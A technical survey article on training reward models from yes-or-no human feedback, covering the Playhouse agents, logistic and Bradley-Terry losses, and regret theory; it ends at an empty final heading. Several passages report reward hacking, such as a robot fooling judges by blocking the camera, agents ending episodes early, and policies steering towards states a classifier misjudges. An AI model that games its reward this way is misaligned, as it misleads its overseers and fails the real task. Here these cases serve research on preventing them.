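# Reward models learned from yes-or-no human judgements of agent behaviour

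## Agents, imitation and learned rewards

A reward model is a neural network trained on human judgements to score an artificial agent's behaviour. Researchers use reward models for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. Someone might watch a simulated robot and press "good" or "bad", or pick the better of two clips, which gives about one bit of information. Given enough of these answers, a network can learn to predict them. A training algorithm can then improve the agent using the predictions, which the network makes far faster than a person could judge the behaviour.

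### An agent in a house

An agent in a simulated house might receive the typed instruction "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom", a worked example that Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) gave their human raters in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The house, which is the agent's environment, is called the Playhouse. It is a 3D world that the AI company DeepMind built in a video-game engine, with a new arrangement of rooms, furniture and toys for each episode.

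At each step the agent receives an observation, which shows only part of the house. In *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), the observation was a colour image, 96 pixels by 72, and the text of the conversation. The agent then takes an action, which can be looking around, moving, grabbing, rotating what it is holding, or typing words. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. One run, recorded as a sequence of observations and actions, is called an episode or trajectory. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) describes an earlier version of the house, in which the agent produced 15 actions a second and human players took 28 seconds on average to carry out an instruction. An agent that took as long would make about 420 decisions per instruction.

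Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that lead to more of it. The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards to come, in which later rewards count for less. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard form:

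$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here π is the policy, s the state of the environment at step t, a the action, R the reward, and E an average over the episodes that the policy produces. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and Abramson and colleagues set it at 0.96. If the only reward were one point for a duck on the shelf, a duck that arrived after 50 steps would be worth about 0.13 at the start, and one that arrived after 100 steps about 0.017. Discounting therefore favours reaching a reward quickly, and at this setting a reward several hundred steps away has almost no value.

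In an Atari game, the reward is the score, which the game supplies. For a simulated walking robot, engineers write a formula; the one that Yu and colleagues cite rewards survival and forward movement and penalises effort. For an instruction to put a duck on a shelf, a programmer could similarly check whether the duck's coordinates lie on the shelf. But that check would cover only one instruction, and the people who played in the Playhouse for the 2021 work typed 778,808 different ones.

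Many requests are also hard to express as coordinates. Abramson and colleagues consider someone who asks another person "to set a cup down near you". People can word and satisfy this request in countless ways, the colour of the cup should not matter, and "near" has no agreed distance. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the example of a request to put a ball close to a box. A reward that grows as the distance shrinks would be highest with the ball inside the box, but the speaker probably wanted it next to the box. Programmers can patch such a formula, but agents are good at exploiting any remaining flaws, a behaviour known as reward hacking. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mention agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

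### Copying people

Another option is to show the agent what to do. Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that the difference between the agent's behaviour and an expert's is a strong learning signal. In behaviour cloning, people perform the task, a computer records what they saw and did, and a network learns to give high probability to the action the person took. This is supervised learning, the technique also used to train networks to label photographs. The 2021 Playhouse recordings contained almost three years of play. Behaviour cloning can work well. In *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) describe a drone that flew down a forest trail after its network had learned from footage from cameras worn by a hiker.

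When a cloned policy acts for itself, it can "run off the rails", as *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* puts it, because each action determines what the agent sees next. Suppose the agent carries the duck into the bedroom and turns a few degrees too far. It now faces a stretch of wall that no human player faced while carrying a duck, so its next action is close to a guess and may take it still further from anything in the recordings. A photo classifier doesn't have this problem, because mislabelling a cat has no effect on the next photograph.

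*KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark built on a table-top ball game, trained a policy by behavioural cloning on 80,000 time steps of human play. The policy learned to track the ball and react when it changed direction, but its peg, the piece a player steers, drifted to the walls, where the human players' pegs did not go. The paper then used increasing amounts of synthetic demonstrations for cloning, up to 5 million steps. The policy's predictions on held-out expert positions steadily improved (R², the share of variation explained, rose from 0.44 to 0.67), but its shortfall in actual play stayed flat. This plateau is what accumulating error would look like, though it may not generalise beyond this one game and small network.

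The errors appear to accumulate less severely with discrete actions than in continuous control, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, defends cloning. It notes that human demonstrations have solved tasks that rival reinforcement-learning methods could not, and advises engineers to check data coverage and training choices before blaming supervised learning itself. One remedy for accumulating errors, DAgger, has an expert supply the right action in the situations the learner actually reaches, so it works only where such an expert is available.

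Better coverage would not solve every problem with cloning. DeepMind notes that cloning treats each moment of an interaction as equally important. Idling made up 69% of the average episode in the 2021 recordings, and cloning trains a policy to reproduce an idle step just as strongly as the step in which a player grabs the duck.

### From judgements to a retrained agent

Judging an agent's behaviour usually takes less skill than demonstrating the task. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) gave the example of piloting a simulated helicopter. Only an expert can demonstrate it, but anyone who can tell good flying from bad can give feedback.

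Most work on learned rewards follows the same loop. The agent acts, and people label some of its episodes. The reward model learns from these labels to score the behaviour people favoured more highly. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent using those scores as its reward, and the retrained agent produces new episodes for people to label.

A reward model is needed because people are too slow to judge everything an agent does in training. Deep reinforcement learning can require thousands of hours of experience, but in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which covers the same project, describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 one-bit answers. Those answers took less than an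 hour of one person's time, while the robot needed about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, which produced a much less elegant backflip.

Between human judgements, the agent relies on the reward model's predictions, and the judgements themselves can be wrong. One of OpenAI's simulated robots was meant to grasp an object but instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the human judges. Abramson and colleagues also describe a learned reward as local, because its scores are useful only for behaviour close to what people have already labelled. People therefore have to keep labelling as the agent's behaviour changes.

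In the simulated house, DeepMind trained agents to imitate human players before bringing in judges, because yes-or-no verdicts on an untrained agent provide little information. Such an agent moves at random and types nonsense. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives the example of an agent that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, so that a judge says "no" about a thousand times before the first "yes". These verdicts are so predictable that each carries about 0.01 bits on average, whereas a verdict on an agent that succeeds half the time can carry a full bit. The backflip robot could start from random movement because people compared its attempts, and one hopeless attempt can still be better than another.

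### Four kinds of one-bit judgement

The oldest of the four is a mark on a single action or state. A trainer watches the agent live and presses one button for good and another for bad, for example good when it turns towards the duck and bad when it turns away. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treat each press as a direct label on what the agent has just done and rely on the trainer to have already weighed the long-term effects, which is demanding. The method also needs a slow task. In their experience, trainers have time to label each action if actions are several seconds apart, but if the agent takes several actions a second, the software must work out which one the trainer meant.

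Raters who mark progress or regress choose which moments to judge. In Abramson and colleagues' study, they moved back and forth through a recorded episode and clicked wherever the agent had got closer to its goal or slipped back. In the duck example, picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf all earn positive marks, while picking up another object or knocking things over earns a negative one. Raters don't have to mark every step or put a number on the progress, but they must recognise useful intermediate steps. Abramson and colleagues worry that people will concentrate on short-term events because those are easier to judge. An agent that clears a toy off the shelf to make room for the duck could well get a negative mark for handling the wrong object.

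The labeller watches the whole episode and gives one verdict on whether the agent carried out the instruction, without having to decide which steps mattered. The learning algorithm has to work that out from a single bit covering some 420 decisions, with no indication of whether the search or the grasp went wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the general trade-off, in which coarse feedback gives people more context, while fine-grained feedback is easier to learn from but tedious to provide. Reasonable labellers may also disagree about where to draw the line between pass and fail, for example if the duck ends up on the shelf and a lamp ends up on the floor.

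For a pairwise preference, the labeller compares two pieces of behaviour and picks the better one, without having to remember a threshold for success. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. Their contractors answered a typical query in three to five seconds and could also call the clips equal or impossible to compare. The clips have to be comparable, such as two attempts at the duck task in the same house. It is hard to rank an attempt at the duck task against an answer to a question about a purple rocket in a different house. Abramson and colleagues turned to marks within a single episode because of this difficulty.

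### Good enough, or better?

A yes-or-no verdict records whether a labeller finds an agent's behaviour acceptable, while a choice between two clips records which behaviour the labeller prefers. A labeller can give two clips the same verdict and still prefer one of them. If two agents deliver the duck, one neatly and one after knocking over a chair, a labeller could pass both while clearly preferring the first. If one agent drops the duck in the bedroom and another never finds it, both fail, but the labeller would still clearly prefer the first.

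The difference also affects the reward model. Adding ten points to every clip's score leaves all comparisons between clips unchanged, so choices alone cannot determine which score should count as zero. Christiano and colleagues simply rescaled their learned rewards to average zero. A model trained only on choices might correctly rank a thousand attempts at the duck without showing whether the best one is any good.

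One weakness of acceptability judgements is that the labeller's internal standard can change. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers expect more as an agent improves, so they might approve of a turn towards the duck early on but be indifferent to it later, though Knox and Stone had not tested this. Kaufmann and colleagues go further, observing that absolute feedback generally depends on the agent's current policy as an unstated baseline. "Good" may then mean little more than "better than usual". Marks of progress are explicitly relative. Abramson and colleagues interpret a positive mark as a preference for the later moment over the earlier one, and an agent can receive several positive marks without ever putting the duck on the shelf.

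### From Tetris to the Playhouse

Before 2008, researchers had trained robotic dogs with click signals, as animal trainers do, and had let users of an online chat world reward a software agent called Cobot. In 2008 Knox and Stone introduced TAMER, which learned a model of the trainer's approval and chose whichever action the model rated highest. In Tetris it cleared about 66 lines a game by its third game, while the earlier learning programs in their comparison had cleared five at most by then. After thousands of games, however, the best of those programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, far more than TAMER ever did. In 2011 two groups independently proposed learning from comparisons between behaviours. Researchers combined both approaches with deep learning in 2017. Christiano and colleagues applied pairwise choices to Atari games and simulated robots. *Deep TAMER* (2017) used approval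 signals to train agents to play Atari Bowling. Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, and every agent then matched or beat its own trainer's average score. By 2022 Abramson and colleagues were using yes-or-no marks to train agents to follow open-ended, spoken-style requests in a 3D world. By DeepMind's count, the project gathered more than 25 years of real-time interaction with hundreds of people.

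## How a yes-or-no judgement becomes a reward

A reward model outputs a number, while the people who train it supply only yeses and noes. Researchers connect the two by reading the number as a prediction of how likely a person is to say yes. The usual conversion is the logistic function:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function turns any score z into a probability p of a yes, between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes about 0.88, and −2 becomes about 0.12. The score z is the natural logarithm of the odds of a yes, ln(p/(1 − p)).

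### Verdicts and marks as classification

Suppose a labeller has watched an episode and recorded a verdict y, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and the network has given the episode the score z. The predicted probability of a pass was σ(z), and that of a fail 1 − σ(z). Training should make the verdicts that people actually gave as probable as possible. To get there, multiply the probabilities over all the episodes, take the logarithm to turn the product into a sum, and flip the sign so that lower is better. The result is the cross-entropy loss, which for one episode is:

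$$L = -\left[\,y \ln \sigma(z) + (1-y)\ln\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\right]$$

An episode with a score of 2 has a loss of 0.13 if the labeller passed it and 2.13 if the labeller failed it. The slope of the loss with respect to the score z is σ(z) − y, the predicted probability of a pass minus the verdict. Training therefore raises the scores of passed episodes and lowers those of failed ones, with the largest changes where the prediction was most wrong.

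Reinforcement learning needs rewards for single steps, though, and the verdict covers hundreds of them. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, describe each step by a list of numbers φ, its features, and assume that the features add up over the episode:

$$P(y = 1) = \sigma\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} w \cdot \phi_h(s_h, a_h)\right)$$

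Training finds the weights w by minimising the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on large weights. The term for one step can then serve as that step's reward. If episodes in which the agent knocks over a lamp fail more often than similar episodes in which it doesn't, the score for knocking over lamps goes down, even though nobody labelled that step.

A policy with a higher average score can have a lower chance of passing, because the logistic curve flattens out at both ends. Suppose one policy's episodes always total 1, while another's total 4 half the time and −1 the other half. The second has the higher average score, 1.5, but people would pass only 63% of its episodes, against 73% for the first. An agent whose total is already high can raise its chance of passing only slightly, so it should avoid risks. Chatterji and colleagues accordingly note that the best policy may have to depend on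 what has already happened in the episode.

Marks on single moments need less guesswork. In *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020), a person looks through recordings of an agent playing Atari games and labels states and actions as good or bad. For states, the loss is the cross-entropy above. For actions, the network outputs the probability that each available action is the best one. If it gives an action probability f, the loss is −ln f when the action is marked good and −ln(1 − f) when it is marked bad. If the network starts with four actions at 0.25 each, a good mark gives a loss of 1.39 and a bad mark only 0.29, because a bad mark rules out one candidate and leaves three. The method assumes that every state has exactly one best action. That assumption may be adequate for bowling, but for an agent looking for a duck, turning left and turning right are often equally good.

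### Paying out a classifier's prediction

The simplest way to turn a classifier's prediction of success into a reward is to apply a threshold. In *PAKT* (2026), which covers robot assembly tasks such as inserting pegs, the robot receives a reward of 1 when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning, describes a smoother reward, the logarithm of the predicted probability. Xiao and colleagues add a bonus of 1 to the game's own reward when the agent takes the action that the network rates best, but only if several copies of the network's output layer largely agree.

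The sign of the reward matters when the agent can end an episode early. If the reward is the logarithm of the predicted probability p, it is never positive, so extra steps cannot raise the total. At p = 0.5 the reward is −0.69 a step, or −69 over a hundred steps, and an agent that can end the episode by falling off a ledge on the first step will do better by falling. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this termination bias. The opposite problem arises with −ln(1 − p), which is never negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes agents that keep collecting this reward without attempting the task. Both papers deal with classifiers that distinguish an expert's behaviour from an agent's, but the same arithmetic applies to a classifier of good and bad behaviour.

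### Comparing two clips

For pairwise preferences, Christiano and colleagues add up the learned rewards of the steps in each clip, which gives a total R_A for clip A and R_B for clip B. They then use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that resembles the rating system for chess players. The probability that a person prefers A is:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \sigma(R_A - R_B)$$

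Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the top gives the second form. A choice is therefore a yes-or-no answer to whether A is better, and its score is the difference between the two totals. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, describes this kind of training as logistic regression on reward differences.

The formula also follows from a simple model of how people choose. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, assume that a labeller perceives each option's true reward plus some random noise, and picks the option that seems better. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the formula gives the exact probability of each choice.

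The loss is again cross-entropy:

$$L = -\left[\,\mu_A \ln P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln P(B \succ A)\right]$$

If the labeller chose A, μ_A is 1 and μ_B is 0. A tie sets both to one half, so training moves the two totals closer together. Christiano and colleagues discard pairs that the labeller could not compare.

Christiano and colleagues also had to allow for careless answers. Under the plain formula, a clip that leads by 10 points should lose about once in 22,000 comparisons, so one careless click would add 10 to the loss and could outweigh dozens of sensible answers. They therefore assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. This changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05, so no single answer can add more than about 3 to the loss.

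Each clip's total is the sum of its steps' rewards, so one answer raises the reward of every step in the preferred clip by the same amount and lowers the reward of every step in the other clip. A clip of a simulated robot contained 15 to 60 steps. The network can learn which steps mattered only by fitting many clips at once.

### Comparing two moments

Abramson and colleagues treat marks of progress and regress as comparisons between earlier and later moments of an episode, rather than as labels for a classifier. They call this inter-temporal Bradley-Terry (IBT) modelling.

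The network reads the episode up to time t, both images and dialogue, and outputs a utility U, a single number for how well things stand at that point. Training takes pairs of moments from the same episode, an earlier one t₁ with utility u₁ and a later one t₂ with utility u₂, and looks at the marks in between. The loss depends on what it finds there:

$$L(t_1,t_2) = \begin{cases} -\ln \sigma(u_2 - u_1) & \text{only positive marks} \\ -\ln \sigma(u_1 - u_2) & \text{only negative marks} \\ C\,(u_2 - u_1)^2 & \text{no marks} \end{cases}$$

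These cases come from the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, which describes the method better than the single equation in the main text, where the sign and order are different. The first two cases apply the Bradley-Terry loss to moments instead of clips. The third keeps the utility flat where the rater saw nothing worth marking, and a constant C sets how strictly it does so. Without this case, the utility could drift up and down between marks, and the agent would be rewarded for behaviour the rater had not marked.

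One mark affects many pairs of moments. In a stretch of 50 moments with a single positive mark in the middle, 625 pairs straddle the mark and 600 lie on one side of it. The straddling pairs push the utilities of the two halves apart, and the other pairs even out the utility within each half, so the utility comes to resemble a step at the mark. If the rater clicks a moment too late, the step shifts slightly, but most pairs are unaffected.

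Training ignores pairs of moments with both positive and negative marks between them. Abramson and colleagues give no reason, but the marks show only whether the agent made progress or lost ground, not how much, so a mixture doesn't determine which moment is better. If the agent picks up the duck and then drops it in another room, the rater has recorded one step forward and one step back, and the duck may be nearer the shelf or further from it. Counting the marks would help only if every mark stood for the same amount of progress. Most of the remaining comparisons are short, because raters placed 14 marks in an average five-minute episode and a long span will often contain both kinds.

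### A worked example

Suppose the utility is 0 at the start of the duck episode, 1.2 after the agent picks up the duck, 0.5 after it drops the duck, and 2.0 after it finally places the duck on the shelf. The rater marked the pick-up and the placing as positive and the drop as negative. These four moments form six pairs:

| Span | Marks | Change in utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to pick-up | positive | +1.2 | −ln σ(1.2) ≈ 0.26 |
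| Pick-up to drop | negative | −0.7 | −ln σ(0.7) ≈ 0.40 |
| Drop to placing | positive | +1.5 | −ln σ(1.5) ≈ 0.20 |
| Start to drop | mixed | +0.5 | ignored |
| Pick-up to placing | mixed | +0.8 | ignored |
| Start to placing | mixed | +2.0 | ignored |

The drop has the highest loss because its gap is the smallest, so the model's prediction of the rater's judgement has the lowest confidence there. Training would widen all three gaps. If raters always approved of picking up the duck, the gap for that event would keep growing, because the loss approaches zero but never reaches it. If raters disagree, the gap stops growing at a value that depends on the share of positive marks. Ignoring unmarked spans, a gap of 1.2 fits best when 77% of the marks on such an event are positive. When raters leave the event unmarked, the squared term pulls the gap back towards zero.

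Abramson and colleagues pay the agent for changes in utility:

$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

The agent in the example receives +1.2 for picking up the duck, −0.7 for dropping it and +1.5 for placing it. Added over the whole episode, the intermediate utilities cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = \big[U(x_1)-U(x_0)\big] + \big[U(x_2)-U(x_1)\big] + \dots + \big[U(x_T)-U(x_{T-1})\big] = U(x_T) - U(x_0)$$

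Here the sum is 1.2 − 0.7 + 1.5 = 2.0, the same as for an agent that placed the duck without dropping it, provided both end at the same utility. The cancellation should also prevent an agent from gaining reward by repeatedly picking up and dropping the duck, as long as the utility U returns to the same value after each cycle. But U depends on the whole history, so it may not return to that value. Training ignores the span from one pick-up to the next, which is mixed because it contains a drop. If every pick-up added 1.2 and every drop took away 0.7, the agent would gain 0.5 per cycle.

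### What discounting changes

The cancellation holds only for an undiscounted sum. The Playhouse agent uses a discount factor of 0.96, so a reward 50 steps away counts for 0.96⁵⁰, or about 0.13, of its value. If an agent picks up the duck after 10 steps, drops it after 30 and places it after 50, the three rewards, discounted to the start, are worth 0.80, −0.21 and 0.19, which add up to about 0.79. An agent that picked up the duck after 10 steps and then stood still holding it would get 0.80. The discounted total is therefore slightly higher for holding the duck than for dropping it and later delivering it, although the final utility is 1.2 for holding and 2.0 for delivering.

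A little algebra shows what the discounted agent is really after. With the discount factor γ, the reward splits into two parts:

$$U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t) = \big[\gamma U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)\big] + (1-\gamma)\,U(x_{t+1})$$

The bracketed term has the form of potential shaping, which moves reward to earlier or later steps. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) builds on a 1999 result that such shaping never changes which policies are best. The rest of the reward is 4% of the current utility at every step, so in a long episode the best policy reaches a high utility early and stays there.

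Discounting worsens a possible problem with the marks themselves. Abramson and colleagues worry that agents may avoid an action people have often marked as a regression, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. Putting down the duck to open a door could be such an action. Its negative reward counts in full immediately, while the reward for reaching the goal 50 steps later counts for an eighth of its value.

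### Predicting the marks instead

Abramson and colleagues also tried a more literal approach, which they call the autoregressive model. At each step, the network predicts whether the rater placed a positive mark, a negative mark or none. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what the rater actually did. During training the network also receives the rater's mark from the previous step, so it can learn, for instance, that raters rarely click twice in a row.

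To use this model as a reward, the software draws a mark at random from the predicted probabilities and gives the agent a reward of +1, −1 or 0 to match. The network then receives the drawn mark in place of the rater's. In the duck example, the agent would most likely get +1, −1 and +1.

The autoregressive reward gives the pick-up and the placing the same value, whereas IBT can learn different values from the pattern of agreement among raters. Drawing the marks at random also adds noise. A step with a 20% chance of a positive mark and a 10% chance of a negative one is worth 0.1 on average, but the agent only ever receives 1, −1 or 0. The predicted timing must also be exact. A network that predicts a mark one step before the rater's click is wrong at both steps, even though it has recognised the event. Since nearly all steps carry no mark, the network can achieve low error by predicting "none"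 everywhere. Agents trained on the autoregressive reward did better than pure imitation but clearly worse than agents trained with IBT.

Taking differences between successive predictions, as IBT does, has had mixed results elsewhere. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) trained a network with memory on simulated labels to predict an episode's total return. They then calculated step rewards by subtracting each partial prediction from the next. These rewards were often poor, probably because training had never involved them. To address this, the researchers had the network output a reward at every step and fitted the sum to the labels. IBT is less prone to this problem because its loss already consists of differences between moments.

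### What the labels leave open

Even unlimited labels can fit more than one reward function. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't determine whether a constant has been added to every step's reward. This constant is harmless if all episodes have the same length. If lengths vary, a positive constant encourages the agent to prolong the episode, and a negative one encourages it to end the episode early, as with the classifiers above. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing variable-length episodes, though they did so because the end of an episode can reveal what the task is.

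Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons could determine the constant if people were also able to compare clips of different lengths, including an empty clip. Few labellers would understand a request to compare a clip with an empty one, but it amounts to asking whether the clip is better than nothing.

In IBT, a constant added to the utility cancels in both the loss and the reward. The reward has a natural zero because the squared term keeps it near zero wherever nothing notable happens, so an idle agent receives roughly no reward. IBT cannot compare episodes, because each comparison stays within a single episode. The network could add 5 to every utility in one episode and subtract 3 from every utility in another without changing the loss. An episode's final utility is therefore not evidence, on its own, that the agent did better than in the previous episode.

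If people always choose the better clip, their choices show the order of the clips but not the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward leaves the order unchanged. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people make more mistakes when the clips are close in reward, so the size of the gap can be worked out from the error rate. A clip that wins 88% of the time has a reward 2 higher than the other clip's. Skalse and colleagues therefore conclude that noisy choices contain more information about the reward than perfect ones, though they add that this depends heavily on the assumed form of the noise and on unlimited data. If a labeller makes more mistakes because they are tired, all the estimated gaps shrink, because the data look the same as if the labeller saw little difference between the clips.

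When outcomes are uncertain, knowing their order is not enough to choose between actions. Suppose breaking the duck is worth 0, leaving it on the bed 1 and placing it on the shelf 3. Throwing it at the shelf, with even odds of success and breakage, is worth 1.5 on average, so it is better than leaving the duck on the bed. If leaving it on the bed is worth 2 instead, the order of the three outcomes is the same, but throwing is now the worse choice.

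Yes-or-no verdicts set a threshold of acceptability, which comparisons alone do not. In a model trained on pass-or-fail labels, a score of 0 means that people would pass the episode half the time. Rho and Lee add such a threshold to comparisons between texts written by a language model by letting the labeller reject all the options. They fix the score of a rejection at 0, so the score of each text is the logarithm of the odds that people choose it over rejecting everything. A positive score then means that the text is acceptable. In their experiment on writing film reviews with a given sentiment, a system that picks the best of several outputs chose an unacceptable one 70% less often with this method.

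The threshold is easy to lose again when engineers rebalance the data, as they often do when successes are rare. Rho and Lee give the formula for how this changes the scores. If 10% of episodes pass and an engineer resamples them so that half pass, every score rises by about 2.2. An episode that people would pass one time in ten is then scored as equally likely to pass or fail. The ranking of episodes stays the same, so a developer who checks only the ranking will not notice the change.

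The loss can also discard the threshold. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) replaces comparisons with ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", which can capture how good an episode is in absolute terms. However, its loss takes one episode from each class and checks only whether the model ranks them correctly. With two classes, this becomes a comparison between a passed episode and a failed one, so adding a constant to all the scores does not change the loss.

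### Getting the network to see

Fourteen clicks in five minutes of video give a network little to learn from, especially if it must also learn to recognise objects. Abramson and colleagues therefore gave the reward model the same architecture as the agent, with one extra output for the utility, and started it from the weights of the policy trained by imitation, which could already recognise objects and follow instructions. A possible drawback is that the reward model starts with the same weaknesses as the agent, so if the imitation policy confuses two toys, the reward model may well confuse them too.

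To keep these abilities from fading, Abramson and colleagues trained the reward model on IBT and two other tasks that need no marks, giving all three losses equal weight. In the first task, the model continued to predict the actions of human players. In the second, which they call contrastive self-supervised learning, it predicted whether an image and a piece of text came from the same episode.

More recent robot reward models start from larger networks and combine several kinds of judgement. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds three losses to a pretrained vision-language model, which takes in both video and text: one for choosing the better of two videos, one for recognising success and one for estimating progress. It sets the progress targets by elapsed time, so a frame halfway through an expert demonstration counts as 0.5. This saves a great deal of manual labelling,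 but an expert who spends half the demonstration looking for an object gets credit for half the task before touching the object. Elapsed time doesn't measure progress in failed attempts, so *Robometer* uses them in comparisons, where an expert's video ranks above a failure. It also cuts all videos to eight frames, to stop the network from judging quality by length. The success loss gives rare successes extra weight, which shifts its zero point in the same way as resampling.

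### Artificial failures

A network can predict most marks without using the instruction. When players ask for a duck, the agent usually goes for a duck and raters usually approve, so the rule "picking things up is good" fits much of the data. To counter this, Abramson and colleagues created artificial failures. With a probability of 0.33 per episode, they either replaced the instruction with one from another episode or replaced something the agent had said with a line from elsewhere. For example, a perfect delivery of the duck might be paired with a request to count the chairs, so the network has to use the request to identify the behaviour as wrong. A swapped instruction can happen to fit the behaviour, but Abramson and colleagues found that this almost never occurred.

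Random swaps mostly produce obvious mismatches. *From Approximation to Emergence*, writing about language models, warns that a reward model trained only on obviously bad examples may learn coarse distinctions and miss subtle ones. *RoboReward* (2026) creates harder cases by taking a video of a robot succeeding and generating other commands that the video satisfies only partly or not at all. A vision-language model checks each command. The researchers also cut successful videos short, so that they end before the task is finished. *RynnValue* (2026), another robot reward model, is also trained partly on mismatched instructions, so that it does not predict steady progress on a task the robot is not doing.

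Swapping text cannot give the network examples of fumbles, so *ReWiND* (2025) plays part of a video backwards. If a robot grasps a cup and the video then runs in reverse for a few frames, the robot seems to drop the cup, and the training target for the reward falls accordingly. Liang and colleagues use the same method.

The researchers produced all of these failures, and a trained agent may find others. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) explains that a policy can seek out states unlike any in the training data, where the classifier mistakenly reports success. Preventing this in advance would require negative examples covering every possible state, so the paper's solution is to ask a person about a modest number of states during training. *SERL* describes an automatic alternative called VICE, which uses every state the agent visits as a negative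 example and retrains the classifier after each iteration. But a good agent also visits successful states, so some of these negatives are mislabelled. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018) presents an early method for agents that follow instructions, which had the same problem and used only some of the agent's states as negatives.

### Setting the volume

The labels don't determine the zero of the reward, or often its scale, so someone has to choose them before training the agent. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward networks on different samples of the data. Each network can have a different zero and scale, so they normalised the outputs separately before averaging them to keep the network with the largest numbers from dominating. To limit memorisation of the labels, they also held back part of the data from each network and tuned the training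 so that the loss on the held-back part stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the rest.

Christiano and colleagues set the standard deviation of the final reward to 1 for simulated robots and 0.05 for Atari games. These values matter only relative to whatever else the agent is learning from, which in their case was a small bonus for varied behaviour. A very large reward would make that bonus negligible. When an agent continues to imitate people while it learns from the reward model, as in the Playhouse, the scale affects how far it departs from the human players. Doubling every utility would leave the order of all behaviours unchanged but roughly double the influence of the judgements relative to the demonstrations.

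## What theory says one-bit feedback can teach

The formulas above fit a score to whatever labels people supply, but they don't determine how many labels an agent needs before it behaves well. Theorists have answered that question for some simplified environments. In the most limited case, the only feedback is a single pass-or-fail verdict at the end of each episode.

### One verdict per episode

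Chatterji and colleagues analyse an agent that acts for H steps, receives one verdict and starts again, in a world with a finite number of states and actions. As in the previous section, the chance of a pass is the logistic function of the episode's score, w · φ, where φ is the episode's feature vector and w is the vector of weights. φ has length at most 1 and w has length at most B, so every score lies between −B and B. The agent knows B and can compute the features, but it has to learn the weights and how the world responds to its actions.

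The measure of learning is regret, the number of passes the agent can expect to lose over N episodes because it did not follow the best policy from the start:

$$\mathcal{R}(N) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \left(V_\star - V^{(t)}\right)$$

Here V is the probability that a policy passes. If the best policy passes 90% of the time and the agent's current policy passes 60% of the time, the episode adds 0.3.

The algorithm is optimistic. After each episode it refits the weights with the cross-entropy loss and counts what has followed each action in each state. It then adds a bonus to the predicted chance of a pass wherever the features or actions are unfamiliar, and runs the policy with the highest inflated prediction. Either that policy does well, or the agent gathers data on something unfamiliar and the bonus there shrinks. With high probability, leaving out logarithms and a term that does not grow with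 N, the regret is at most about:

$$\left[H\sqrt{(H+S)SA} + H^2 + \sqrt{\kappa d}\,\big(d^3 + B^{3/2}\big)\right]\sqrt{N}$$

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, d is the number of features, and κ measures how flat the logistic curve gets. The total loss grows with the square root of N, so one bit of feedback per episode is enough for the average loss per episode to fall towards zero in the long run. Halving that average takes about four times as many episodes.

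On a grid of 10 by 15 squares with four moves and 30 steps, the first term of the regret bound alone is about 9,900√N. Regret can never exceed N, so the bound is uninformative until about 97 million episodes. Chatterji and colleagues trained an agent on a grid of that size, where an episode passed if the agent spent the last three steps at or next to a goal. The agent learned a good policy, but they used a standard policy-gradient method, which makes the actions in passed episodes more likely. The experiment therefore supports the general idea of learning from one-bit feedback but doesn't test the optimistic algorithm.

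### The flat ends of the curve

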